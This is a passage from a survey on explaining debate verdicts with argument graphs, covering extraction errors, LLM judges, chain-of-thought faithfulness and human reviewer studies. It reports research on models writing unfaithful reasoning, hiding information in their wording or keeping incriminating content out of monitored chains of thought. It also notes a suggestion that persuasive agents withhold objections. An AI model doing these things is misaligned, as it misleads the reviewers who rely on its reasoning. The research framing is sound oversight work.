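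The guarantee about the computation covers only a dispute tree or a minimal set that a program derives from the graph. If an LLM then rewrites the tree as a readable paragraph, it may drop a reply or add a reason, so someone has to compare the paragraph with the tree.

### A wrong attack in the patch debate

Suppose nobody in the patch debate answered f, the objection that the patch was never tested under load. One debater wrote, "A load test ran last night on the current release, so the equipment is free for the patch today." The extractor kept the first six words as argument g and recorded g as an attack on f. The debater was offering to test the patch, but the extractor turned the offer into a claim that the test had taken place. A correct graph would have no attack on f, so a, the claim that the patch is safe, would be rejected.

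Every explanation method covered so far describes this incorrect graph correctly. Both dispute trees and both compact explanations rely on g to answer f, and g is a necessary argument. With the scores used earlier, g→f has the largest positive influence by every measure, and a has a strength of 0.557 when it should have 0.133. None of these results indicates that the debater never made the reply g→f. Checking with a second method would not help, because it would start from the same graph.

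The explanations do show the reviewer where to look. Under the grounded semantics, g→f is the only attack whose removal alone overturns the verdict, so she should compare it with the transcript first. That check won't reveal an attack the extractor left out, such as another debater's objection to g.

A wrongly recorded attack is also different from a bad argument. If the debater had cited the test as an answer to f, but the test ran on another build, the graph would be faithful to the debate even though the debater was wrong about the test. The reviewer needs the transcript to find the extractor's mistake and the test log to find the debater's.

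Argumentative LLMs write their arguments directly into the graph, so they have no transcript to misread, but the relations can still be wrong. An LLM that is asked for an argument against a claim may write something that is irrelevant or even supports the claim, and the system will record it as an attack because it requested one.

Errors of this kind were common in recent tests. In *From Argument Components to Graphs*, Baba and Chudziak (2026) had Gemini 2.5 models label 2,407 pairs of statements from student essays as support, attack or unrelated. The best method had an F1 score of 0.427 on attacks and 0.630 on supports. For attacks, F1 combines the share of recorded attacks that are right with the share of real attacks that the system finds. The attack score is imprecise because the essays contained 42 attacks. Debates may also be easier than essays because their attacks are more frequent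 and explicit. Sanayei and colleagues asked LLMs to reconstruct the attacks and supports in short online debates and got an average F1 of 0.71 with worked examples. If both shares were about 0.7 for the patch debate, the extractor would miss two of the seven attacks and record two false ones. Newer models probably do better, but one wrong attack was enough to reverse this verdict.

### Which errors an exact check can find

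Systems that build argument graphs usually rely on another LLM to check them. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, tested whether this is a good use of an LLM. They took existing human-drawn argument graphs of 112 short texts, each graph with three to ten nodes, and converted them to a fixed format. They then made 404 altered copies with one defect each. An LLM reviewer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, examined every original and every altered copy three times.

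| Defect | Graphs | Found in at least one of three runs | Found in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A required field is missing | 111 | 96% | 93% |
| Two items have the same identifier | 111 | 100% | 100% |
| A link points to something that does not exist | 112 | 100% | 100% |
| Supports form a loop | 70 | 97% | 97% |

The LLM was good at finding defects, but it objected to 11 of the 112 correct graphs. Its verdict changed between identical requests on 6.2% of the correct graphs. It made more false objections to graphs with exceptions, which are premises that block an argument, and it sometimes treated an exception as support for the argument it blocked. A conventional program found all 404 defects and made no false objections. It took about a millisecond per graph, while the LLM took nearly three seconds.

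The program's perfect score is unsurprising, because the researchers defined the defects as violations of rules that the program enforces. The study gives good reason not to use an LLM for mechanical checks, but it doesn't test how well either method detects a misreading, since none of the four defects is a well-formed link that misrepresents the text.

The wrong attack g→f would pass every mechanical check that Bąba and Chudziak describe. Both arguments exist, their identifiers are unique, and the attack creates no loop. The program also checks that each statement's text appears in the source, and "A load test ran last night" appears in the transcript.

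They propose, but have not yet implemented, a further layer of checks that would compute the grounded semantics and flag any graph whose main claim came out undecided or defeated. In an essay that argues for a thesis, such a result could well indicate a mistake in the graph, but in a debate the main claim can legitimately lose. For the patch, this check would pass the wrong graph, where a is accepted, and flag the correct one, where f defeats a.

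Bąba and Chudziak also point out that argumentative LLMs compute verdicts from graphs whose base scores and edge polarities (attack or support) nobody checks. A program can confirm that a score lies between 0 and 1 and that every edge has a permitted label, but not that 0.8 is a sensible score or that "attack" is the right label. A program also can't enforce a rule that nobody has written down. When the researchers had an LLM generate graphs from the same texts, it used only permitted values in the fields where they had listed them, but 24 of the 112 graphs contained invalid values in a field without such a list.

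For the patch debate, the work divides roughly as follows.

| Possible error | What can find it |
|---|---|
| An attack refers to an argument that isn't in the graph | An exact check |
| The text of g does not appear in the transcript | An exact check |
| g did not answer f | A person who reads the transcript |
| The extractor left out an objection to g | A person who reads the transcript |
| The base score of g is too high | A person who can judge the evidence |
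| The load test never took place | Evidence from outside the debate |

An LLM could help with the errors that can be caught only by reading the transcript. Bąba and Chudziak would use one for this and leave whatever it cannot settle to people. This work would be easier if the format required the extractor to store, with every attack, the full passage in which the debater makes it. A reviewer could then compare g→f with the sentence about the current release in a few seconds, though she would still have to read the rest of the transcript to find missing attacks.

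### Why the model produced these arguments

Even a perfect record of the debate would not show why a debater claimed that a load test had taken place, or why an LLM scored that argument 0.8. The debater may have read a log, or it may have invented the test because it needed an answer to f. Reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, may not settle this, because a chain of thought can omit what influenced the answer. Freedman and colleagues and Dejl and colleagues contrast argument graphs with chains of thought.

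In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) measured how often reasoning models acknowledge a hint that changed their answer. He tested 12 open-weight models on 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints that pointed to a particular answer. The hint changed the model's answer in 10,276 cases. The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in between 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of these cases, depending on the model. For sycophancy hints, which invite the model to agree with someone else's answer, the rate was only 53.9%. A keyword count found signs of acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but only 28.6% of their final answers, so a user who sees only the answer may get a much less faithful account.

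These rates are approximate. In related work, Young found that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The test also covers only influences that an experimenter plants, because only their effects are known.

There is also evidence in favour of models' explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They asked 18 models to make decisions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. Other LLMs then predicted each model's decision on a slightly different case, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

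gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, for example, the gain is 0.05 / 0.20 = 25%. The 18 models gained between 11% and 37%. Explanations written by other models helped less, even when those models were stronger, which suggests that a model has some information about its own decisions that other models lack.

However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and gave the principle of not taking active measures as its reason, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and the women.

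These methods measure different things. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) notes that all existing measures of faithfulness are proxies, because there is no ground truth for the model's underlying reasoning. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input, so a single run is weak evidence for or against faithfulness.

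Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three ways a chain of thought can be unfaithful. A model may settle on an answer first and justify it afterwards. It may need the extra computation that writing allows, but write words that don't reflect that computation. Or it may hide information in its choice of words. Each problem needs a different test, and as of mid-October 2026 none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported tests covering all three. Anthropic's internal scores still show some unfaithful reasoning, though less in its more powerful models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it.

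A faithful chain of thought may still be hard to check. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied models that look for security flaws in code. Changing a model's internal activity along a direction linked to one of its stated reasoning steps altered some of its answers, which is modest evidence that the stated reasoning was connected to the real computation. Yet a jury of three LLMs, which had the code, the reasoning and the correct answer, labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. It unanimously accepted one analysis that described a memory error the code could not produce. Li and colleagues conclude that anyone who claims a model's reasoning supports oversight should state which property they tested and which they only assumed. The same practice would help with argument graphs, where readers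 can easily mistake a proof about how the verdict was computed for evidence about the LLM.

### What a computed verdict adds

Something that a model's chain of thought never mentions can still affect its answer. A model could write a careful discussion of locks and threads, then approve the patch because the prompt mentioned that the release manager was in favour. When the verdict is computed from an argument graph, the same remark can change it only by changing something in the graph, such as an argument, an attack or a score.

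The remark could still change the verdict. With the other base scores kept as before, a passes the threshold of 0.5 only if its own base score is at least about 0.63. Suppose an LLM would normally score a at 0.6, but the remark about the release manager raises this to 0.7. The strength of a then rises from 0.478 to 0.557, and the patch passes. The dispute trees, minimal sets and attribution scores would all be correct about the computation, but none would mention the release manager. Computing the verdict therefore confines the kind of omission that Young measured to the inputs of the semantics, but does not remove it.

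That is still useful, because a reviewer can often judge an input without knowing where it came from. If she can open the log of last night's test, it matters little whether the debater read the log or guessed. She can also ask what evidence supports a score of 0.7 and lower the score if there is none. She can remove g→f from the graph and see that the verdict depended on it, whereas finding a false step in a chain of thought doesn't tell her whether the answer depended on that step.

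The model's reasons matter more when the reviewer cannot check an argument herself. They also matter when she wants to know what the system left out, because an LLM biased towards the release could omit an objection. If the system built the graph several times from the same material, differences between the versions might reveal some omissions and unstable scores, but not a bias that affected every version in the same way.

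### When an LLM is the judge

If an LLM judge decides who won a debate, a developer could extract an argument graph from the transcript, compute a dispute tree from it and present the tree as the reason for the judge's decision. The tree would be faithful to the computation on the graph, but the judge may never have performed that computation.

Sanayei and colleagues provide the best evidence on how closely LLMs follow a semantics when they judge debates. They compared rankings from GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B with rankings from QuAD, the semantics from which DF-QuAD was developed, giving every argument a base score of 0.5. They used 19 debates from the website DebatePedia and the three acts of *Twelve Angry Men*, in which people had already recorded the attacks and supports. The table gives the average rank correlations by debate.

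| Debate | Arguments | Plain instruction | Worked examples with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DebatePedia | 13 on average | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| *Twelve Angry Men*, act 1 | 39 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| *Twelve Angry Men*, act 2 | 33 | −0.02 | 0.28 |
| *Twelve Angry Men*, act 3 | 11 | 0.25 | 0.43 |

Agreement was lower for the two long acts. DeepSeek R1, a model trained for step-by-step reasoning, was no better than the others on the play and worse than all of them on DebatePedia, where it often did not follow the required format.

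A further experiment gives a more direct reason to doubt that these models were doing anything like QuAD. The researchers changed the order of the arguments but not which attacked or supported which. QuAD gives the same ranking in any order, but with worked examples, Llama 3 70B's correlation with QuAD fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on DebatePedia and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. Its rankings therefore depended partly on the order, and an explanation based on the semantics would leave this out, just as a chain of thought can leave out a hint that influenced the answer.

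A judge could reach the same verdict as the grounded semantics in every case, but for different reasons. For example, a judge that approved every short patch could match the grounded semantics on a hundred short patches that happened to be safe, and a dispute tree would then be the wrong explanation for all hundred decisions.

*Latent Debate* (2025) builds an argument graph as a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates an LLM's true-or-false decisions, and tests it by how often its decisions match the LLM's. A high match rate supports using the graph to predict the LLM, but is only weak evidence that the LLM weighed those arguments. *Towards a Framework for Evaluating Explanations in Automated Fact Verification* (Kotonya and Toni, 2024) defines an argumentative explanation as a set of arguments with attacks and supports that includes the prediction and parts of the input. It treats faithfulness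 as a separate property, and a graph can meet the definition even if the model being explained never used it.

A developer who wants to present a tree as the judge's reason could at least test it by editing the transcript. With the original patch debate, the grounded semantics makes these predictions:

| Change to the transcript | Predicted verdict |
|---|---|
| Delete g, the reply about the load test | Changes to rejected |
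| Delete h, the reply about the removed thread | Stays accepted |
| Change the order of the arguments | Stays accepted |
| Make f longer without adding a new point | Stays accepted |

If the judge rejects the patch after f becomes longer, the tree has left out something that affected the verdict. Passing many such tests, which are similar to how Mayne and colleagues test explanations, would show that the tree predicts the judge's behaviour, but not how the judge reached its decision. A developer who needs an explanation guaranteed to match the decision procedure should use the argumentation semantics to compute the verdict. If the LLM remains the judge, the interface should label the tree as a separate calculation and tell the reviewer when the two verdicts differ.

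## How people read and choose argumentative explanations

An accurate explanation of how a verdict was computed can still fail to convince a reviewer whose way of weighing arguments differs from the semantics used. A dispute tree, for example, depends on the reader accepting a claim again once the objection to it has been defeated. Researchers have tested whether people do this, which arguments they pick to explain a verdict, and which explanations they like, but have done much less to test what people understand.

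### Whether an answered objection still counts

Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, asked 20 people in offices, shopping malls and open spaces in Dubai to rate conclusions from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). In one of the six examples, participants first read the argument that Alex's car will halt because its battery isn't working. They then read an attack on this argument, that the battery works because someone changed it today. Finally, they read a reply to the attack, that the garage was closed today, so nobody changed the battery.

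Participants' average confidence in the conclusion across the six examples was 5.9 at first, 4.0 after the attack and 5.2 after the reply. Both grounded and preferred semantics accept the conclusion after the reply, a pattern called reinstatement. Participants' confidence also rose after the reply, but they regained less than two thirds of what they had lost.

This may be partly because the replies were not completely convincing. In a separate check with 18 people, the reply lowered confidence in the attacking arguments' conclusions only from 5.1 to 4.1, about the middle of the scale. If people still half believe an objection, it makes sense for them to remain less confident in the claim. A gradual semantics behaves similarly. In the weighted patch debate, e's reply to d restores most of the strength of c (the lock), but not all.

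As another explanation, Rahwan and colleagues suggest that participants may set aside their own doubts about an argument until the experimenter raises an objection, and then start thinking of others. In *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen tested this idea in three experiments with 130 volunteers each, of whom 309 finished in total. The first experiment repeated the original design and again found incomplete recovery, with an average of 5.61 for the argument alone and 5.21 after the attack and reply. In the second, participants saw all three arguments at once, so no objection could come as a surprise. Their average was 5.12, no higher than the 5.21 in the first. In the third, participants first read the general rules behind the arguments, such as that nobody can change a battery when the garage is closed. This raised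 confidence both before the attack and after the reply, but a similar gap remained. These results do not support the explanation that Rahwan and colleagues suggest.

Participants may also have had a different argument graph in mind. The experimenters treated the new battery as a one-way attack on the first argument. But "the battery works" and "the battery does not work" contradict each other, so a reader could reasonably see an attack in both directions. If so, the grounded semantics would leave the conclusion undecided, just as it leaves the patch undecided when f and g attack each other. *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017) raises the same problem for dialogues, where people can disagree about which graph represents the exchange, and suggests that they can make this disagreement part of the discussion. When a reviewer rejects a computed verdict, the interface should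 therefore ask whether she disputes one of the attacks before treating the rejection as a failure to follow the reasoning.

Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues also warn against changing a semantics just because people don't follow it. People are often bad at reasoning with probabilities, but this doesn't count against probability theory. The researchers still expect a good theory of argument to use concepts that people find natural, and the experiments on reinstatement support the view that attack and defence are such concepts.

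### Which semantics comes closest

The choice of semantics matters when a claim has two incompatible defences. If the only answers to b were that the other thread is gone and that that thread now reads its own copy of the data, preferred semantics would accept the patch, but grounded semantics would leave the patch undecided.

Rahwan and colleagues tested this pattern, known as floating reinstatement, in a second study with 47 people. One group read a single reply to the objection, and the other read two replies that contradicted each other. Confidence in the claim recovered by a similar amount in both groups, and the recovery did not depend on whether participants preferred one of the two replies. This result favours preferred semantics, although a study with fewer than 25 people per group could easily miss a moderate difference.

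More complicated debates gave a different result. In *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"*, Cramer and Guillaume (2019) gave 61 undergraduates arguments about buried treasure on an imaginary island. In every attack, one islander called another untrustworthy, so students couldn't rely on general knowledge. Each student judged half of the 12 graphs, which had three to eight arguments each, and saw both the text and a diagram. Students marked each argument as accepted, rejected or undecided, discussed the set in a small group, and then gave a final individual answer.

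Cramer and Guillaume compared these answers with six semantics, including CF2. CF2 divides the graph into groups of arguments that can all reach one another through attacks. Within each group, it selects conflict-free sets that are as large as possible, without requiring them to defend themselves. It then rules out any arguments in later groups that the selected ones attack. CF2 therefore treats a loop of three arguments like a loop of two, whereas preferred semantics accepts no argument in an isolated loop of three.

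| Semantics | Correct predictions, all 61 students | Correct predictions, subgroup of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| CF2 | 75.5% | 79.8% |
| Grounded | 75.0% | 73.1% |
| Preferred | 68.4% | 73.7% |

The close result for grounded semantics is less impressive than it looks, because grounded semantics leaves 48 of the 60 arguments undecided. Someone who ticked "undecided" every time would have matched it on 80% of them. Cramer and Guillaume found that 22 students used a similar strategy, choosing "undecided" whenever there was some reason for doubt. The subgroup in the table consists of the 27 students whose answers were mostly coherent but departed from the grounded prediction at least once. This selection was bound to make grounded semantics look worse, but the advantage of CF2 over preferred semantics is still informative. *SCF2* (2019) reports that on 11 of the 12 graphs, most of these students agreed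 with CF2, but only 33% did on the remaining graph, which contained a loop of six arguments.

An earlier study by Cramer and Guillaume used simpler graphs and realistic topics, and there preferred semantics and CF2 both predicted answers better than grounded semantics. They suggest that the island debates were harder and so led more people to choose "undecided", but they have not tested this.

The original patch debate has no loops, so all these semantics give it the same verdict. The reviewer is more likely to disagree with the semantics when debaters contradict each other directly. If the grounded semantics leaves a claim undecided only because two answers to an objection conflict, the explanation should make clear that either answer would be enough to defeat the objection, since many readers will think the claim has survived.

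### Showing people the argument graph

Supporters of formal argumentation often claim that a diagram makes a debate easier to follow. *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics* (Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic, 2022) tested this with master's students at the University of Belgrade who had no background in argumentation theory. They all read sets of two to four short arguments and rated the strength of each argument from 1 to 4. One group also saw a ready-made diagram of the attacks between the arguments.

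The paper gives inconsistent sample sizes, but its percentages are possible only if 57 students saw the diagrams and 41 had only the text. The researchers measured how often the ratings followed principles that theorists have proposed for gradual semantics.

| Principle | Text only | Text and diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Unconnected arguments don't affect the ranking | 73.1% | 88.8% |
| Arguments in equivalent positions in one graph get equal ratings | 71.5% | 91.4% |
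| Two debates with the same graph get the same ranking | 24.9% | 63.5% |
| An unattacked argument ranks above any attacked one | 47.3% | 73.0% |
| An unattacked argument gets the highest rating | 38.8% | 57.2% |

All five differences were statistically significant, and the largest was for debates that had the same graph but different topics. Ratings were also more consistent among students who saw the diagrams.

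Readers who follow the principles more closely don't necessarily judge better. To give two debates with the same graph the same ranking, a reader has to ignore what the arguments are about. That suits an abstract graph, but a reviewer should probably not treat a load test and a rumour as equally strong just because they occupy the same position. Some of the principles also require distinctions that the semantics used for the patch doesn't make. The grounded semantics accepts both c, which d attacks, and e, which nothing attacks, without ranking one above the other. Vesic and colleagues think the requirement to give every unattacked argument the highest rating may be too strong, since people can doubt a statement that nobody has challenged.

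*Human compliance with computational argumentation principles* reports a follow-up study that partly replicated the benefit of diagrams. The benefit did not extend to the principles added in that study, including simple reinstatement. This exception is important because readers of a dispute tree have to follow reinstatement at every defended argument. Participants who had no diagram complied better when they drew one themselves, and a brief tutorial also helped on several principles. A team could therefore reasonably train its reviewers with a few small examples before relying on diagrams without further explanation.

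### Which arguments people choose to explain a verdict

*Relevant Explanations in Formal Argumentation, an Empirical Study*, a master's thesis from Utrecht, reports a study in which 127 participants constructed explanations of why an argument was accepted in several scenarios. The study compared these with formal explanations based on two definitions of relevance, both of which require the chosen arguments to be connected to the one being explained. Participants' choices broadly agreed with these definitions. They preferred small explanations made up of direct defenders, which are arguments that attack an attacker of the claim.

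In the conference paper *Related Explanations in Formal Argumentation, an Empirical Study* (2024), participants also selected arguments from a graph to explain another argument. The paper compares their choices with related admissibility, the condition Fan and Toni use to define explanations, and with a variant called directly related admissibility, and concludes that both are cognitively plausible. The similar title and task suggest that the paper reports the thesis data, but its abstract doesn't give the number of participants or mention the thesis. Until someone confirms that the samples were separate, the paper and the thesis are best treated as one result.

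According to the thesis, the difficulty of the task may have affected the answers. Participants could find a direct defender by following two attacks back from the claim, but had to trace a longer chain to include the defender's own defence. So a participant who got tired or lost would tend to produce the same short explanation as one who thought it was best. Researchers could tell these cases apart by giving people complete short and long explanations and asking which they prefer, or by testing whether answers get longer when a program highlights the relevant chains.

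Even if the participants did prefer to write short explanations, that would not show that people want to receive short ones. The participants could see the whole graph, including any arguments they left out, but a reviewer who reads only the explanation can't see the rest of the graph.

### What physicians and shoppers preferred

*A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of experts reading finished explanations. Eight physicians from two German hospitals read ten short reports on real patients who had briefly lost consciousness. The possible diagnoses were an epileptic seizure, fainting, and a seizure with psychological causes. For each patient, the physicians first gave their own diagnosis and then rated three explanations of an AI diagnosis on a scale from 1 to 5.

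- An attribution explanation named two features of the case that supported the diagnosis.
- A counterfactual explanation named changes that would have led to each of the other diagnoses.
- An exclusion explanation gave reasons for ruling out each of the other diagnoses.

The researchers call all three explanations argumentative because each presents a statistical model's output as reasons, but none uses an attack graph. The study therefore doesn't show whether argumentative explanations work better than other kinds. The exclusion explanation is the closest to a dispute tree because it gives reasons against rival conclusions.

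The physicians rated attribution explanations the most comprehensible and plausible of the three types. All three types had median ratings above 3 for comprehensibility, but the physicians rated completeness lower, and most said they would not use a similar explanation with a colleague. The ranking is tentative because there were so few raters and no reported significance test.

The design also favoured attribution explanations in one respect. If the model's two most influential features were not on a list of features that medical experts considered relevant to the diagnosis, the researchers replaced them with less influential features from the list. This probably made the explanations more plausible to physicians, but it made them less faithful to the model. An explanation can therefore get a high plausibility rating because it leaves out what actually produced the result.

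The ratings show what the physicians preferred, but the study did not test what they understood. The physicians agreed or disagreed with the statement "The explanation is comprehensible", but were not asked to predict what the model would do with a slightly different patient. They also had little need for the explanations to understand the cases. All eight gave the correct diagnosis in eight of the ten cases, and their average confidence across all cases was 4.13 out of 5.

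In their own explanations, the physicians often justified a diagnosis by excluding the others, yet they gave the system's exclusion explanations low ratings. In interviews, they objected that the system used the same kinds of explanation for every case, however simple or ambiguous. They also had no information about how reliable the explanations were or how certain the prediction was, and said this made them reluctant to trust the system. A reviewer of an AI debate might want similar information, such as how often the extractor misreads an attack.

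In an earlier study of lower-stakes decisions, *Argumentation-Based Explanations in Recommender Systems*, Naveed, Donkers and Ziegler asked 60 students to choose a digital camera from five recommendations in a mock-up shopping system. Each student saw one of three explanations. The simplest was that other users had rated the cameras highly. The personalised one was that the cameras matched the student's preferences and those of similar users. The argumentative one added expert reviews, advice for different kinds of photography, and reasons against each camera. These are the average ratings out of 5.

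| Rating | Simple | Personalised | Argumentative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the explanation | 2.87 | 3.75 | 4.35 |
| Enough information | 3.50 | 3.85 | 4.20 |
| Overall satisfaction | 3.30 | 3.60 | 4.15 |
| Confidence and trust | 3.48 | 3.50 | 3.80 |

The argumentative version did significantly better than the simple one on the first three ratings, but not on trust. In the main analysis, it had no significant advantage over the personalised version. Since the argumentative version also contained more information, students may have liked the extra detail rather than the structure of argument and counterargument. That structure came from Toulmin's model of a claim with its evidence and backing, not from an attack graph.

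Naveed and colleagues also conclude that only people with an intuitive thinking style benefited. The evidence for this is weak, because they treated almost every score on the thinking-style questionnaire as a separate category. With 60 students, that left very little data for each comparison.

### When people prefer an explanation that hides an objection

A preference for small sets of direct defenders doesn't favour either of the two short explanations of the verdict on the patch. One consists of g and h, which nobody disputed, and the other consists of c and g, which leaves out the objection that the lock is released too early (d) and the reply that the log supporting that objection is old (e).

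A developer might leave such exchanges out because, in the experiments on reinstatement, mentioning an objection lowered confidence in the claim even when a reply followed. Rahwan and colleagues advise that artificial agents trying to persuade people may do better not to reveal an objection, even one they can answer. If a developer judged explanations by how confident they made the reviewer, an explanation giving only c and g, without the dispute over the lock, might well score higher than the full account.

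However, a reviewer who becomes a little less confident after learning about d and e may be justified, because e could be wrong. An explanation should help her reach the level of confidence that the evidence supports, and preference ratings don't measure whether it does.

People don't always dislike unfavourable information. The students choosing cameras gave their highest ratings to the version that included reasons against each camera. Those reasons were drawbacks to weigh rather than objections that someone had answered, so the result doesn't transfer directly to explanations that include answered objections. But it weakens the claim that users will reject any explanation that includes an objection.

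A better test would ask questions with correct answers. Suppose h is missing from the patch debate, so the claim depends on the lock. Half the participants would read only c and g, and the others would also read d and e. The researchers could ask everyone whether any debater disputed the lock, and whether the patch would still pass if the log turned out to be current. It would not, because d would then defeat c. Someone who read only c and g might find the explanation clear and still be unable to answer either question. The test could also include a short version that marks c as challenged and lets readers open the arguments about it.

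### Long debates on technical questions

The largest graphs in these experiments had eight arguments, the same number as the patch debate, and most had four or fewer. An AI debate about a real software release could contain dozens of longer arguments full of technical terms. A reader can keep three arguments about a car battery in mind at once, but with fifty she has to decide which to read closely and remember how a reply on one page affects an objection several pages earlier.

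The participants also differed from likely reviewers. Most were students, volunteers or passers-by with nothing at stake, and in several studies the researchers deliberately chose topics on which prior knowledge would not help. But in a technical review, an engineer who knows the code may reject c immediately, while someone less familiar with it may be unable to judge either c or d. Only the study by Liedeker and colleagues involved experts in their own field, and its explanations contained just two features for each diagnosis.

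Identifying attacks is difficult even in small examples. Vesic and colleagues gave students a short tutorial, then asked them to match a text containing three arguments with one of three diagrams, and only about 75% chose correctly. Reviewers may disagree about the graph more often in longer debates, which would make it harder to tell whether they disagree with the semantics.

Explanations may help more as problems become harder. In a study of conflicts between people and artificial agents, Raymond, Gunes and Prorok (*Culture-Based Explainable Human-Agent Deconfliction*, 2020) found that explanations made the task seem significantly less challenging when the rules were more complex. But a task can seem easier to someone who has misunderstood it, so this finding doesn't replace a test of comprehension.

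If difficult graphs lead people to choose "undecided", as the island experiment may suggest, a reviewer of a long debate might give that answer because she has lost track, even though the semantics has settled every argument. To distinguish this from a real dispute, the system could ask her which argument she considers unresolved, then show her the attacks on it and any replies.

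## Whether reviewers catch more wrong verdicts

A reviewer can like an explanation and answer questions about it correctly without getting any better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. That ability matters most when she has to approve the patch. Counting only the errors she catches doesn't adequately measure it, because a reviewer who overturns verdicts freely will catch many errors but also overturn many right verdicts.

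### When review improves accuracy

Suppose a two-way verdict, such as safe or not safe, is right with probability p. A reviewer overturns a share h of the wrong verdicts and a share f of the right ones. The cases that end up right are the right verdicts she leaves alone and the wrong ones she overturns:

accuracy after review = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)h

Review helps if this is greater than p, which simplifies to f < h(1 − p)/p. With p = 0.9 and h = 0.5, for example, 100 of every 1,000 verdicts are wrong and she corrects 50 of them. Review then helps only if she overturns fewer than 50 of the 900 right ones, which means f must be below about 0.056. If she corrects those 50 but overturns one right verdict in ten, accuracy falls from 90% to 86%.

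The limit on f gets stricter as the system gets more accurate. With the same h, the limit is nearly 0.17 when 75% of verdicts are right and about 0.005 when 99% are.

By the same reasoning, adding an explanation to the review raises accuracy if (1 − p) times the change in h is greater than p times the change in f. At p = 0.9, h has to rise by more than nine percentage points for every point that f rises. An explanation could also raise accuracy without helping reviewers catch more errors, if it stops them from overturning correct verdicts.

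*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of LLMs as overseers, gives an example with a 99% hit rate (h) and a 58% false-alarm rate (f). At p = 0.9, an overseer with those rates would catch nearly every error but cut accuracy from 90% to about 48%.

Accuracy weights all mistakes equally, which may be wrong for a patch. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge human oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. If deploying an unsafe patch is five times as harmful as delaying a safe one, a reviewer of "safe" verdicts with p = 0.9 and h = 0.5 does more good than harm as long as f is below about 0.28. Studies should report h and f separately so that each team can decide how heavily to weight each kind of mistake.

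### Human judges of AI debates

No published controlled study seems to have compared how well people review or contest verdicts computed from argument graphs of AI debates, with and without the explanation. The corrections to ArgEval improved its labels, but the researchers who made them had the right answers. The evidence below is indirect because it comes from people who judged debates without a graph or reviewed other kinds of AI output.

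The newest evidence, from October 2026, is the study by Carro and colleagues in which human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6%. The 92 participants in the debate condition first chose between two statements and rated their confidence. One pair concerned whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. The participants then read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each limited to 100 words per turn, and chose again. In another condition, 80 people questioned a single AI adviser that argued for either the true or the false statement.

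The paper reports how many people changed their minds in each direction, so one can work out h and f for their initial beliefs.

| | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected (h) | Right answers abandoned (f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 38 of 92 | 53 of 92 | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Single adviser | 41 of 80 | 39 of 80 | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

The adviser corrected about the same share of wrong answers as the debate did, but also talked people out of nearly half their right ones. Debate's advantage in this experiment came from a low f. The adviser also raised average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, while accuracy fell slightly.

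These rates are for people's own beliefs, and people might treat a computed verdict differently. If the debate rates carried over, review would help only when fewer than about 77% of verdicts were right. If 90% of verdicts were right, review would lower accuracy to about 84%. Debate may therefore help people form a judgment on an unfamiliar question but be a poor way to check a system that is usually right.

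The gain in the debate condition has a p-value (unrelated to p in the formula) of .028 after correction for multiple tests. If debates were as likely to change a right answer to a wrong one as the reverse, a split as uneven as 19 to 4 would be rare, so chance is a poor explanation of the gain. The p-value does not mean that debate has a 97.2% probability of working, and it does not show whether the true gain is near 16 points. Most of the improvement came from people who began with a false belief about the general topic. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, which is still worse than guessing.

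Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit transfers to a new question. Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. Before the debate, 50.6% were right about the first question, and afterwards 58.4% were right about the second. After correction for multiple tests, the p-value for whether the second figure beats guessing is 1.0. Some transfer could still have occurred, since without the correction 52 right answers out of 89 would give a p-value of about .14, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 67%. But the result is too weak to support the paper's claim that the benefit transfers. There is not yet good reason to assume that a reviewer who reads a debate about one patch will judge the next patch better.

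Carro and colleagues describe mixed results from earlier experiments. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Khan and colleagues reported a similar benefit in 2024 with LLMs as debaters. That year, Kenton and colleagues used weaker LLMs as judges and found that debate had no consistent advantage over answering directly unless the debaters had such hidden information.

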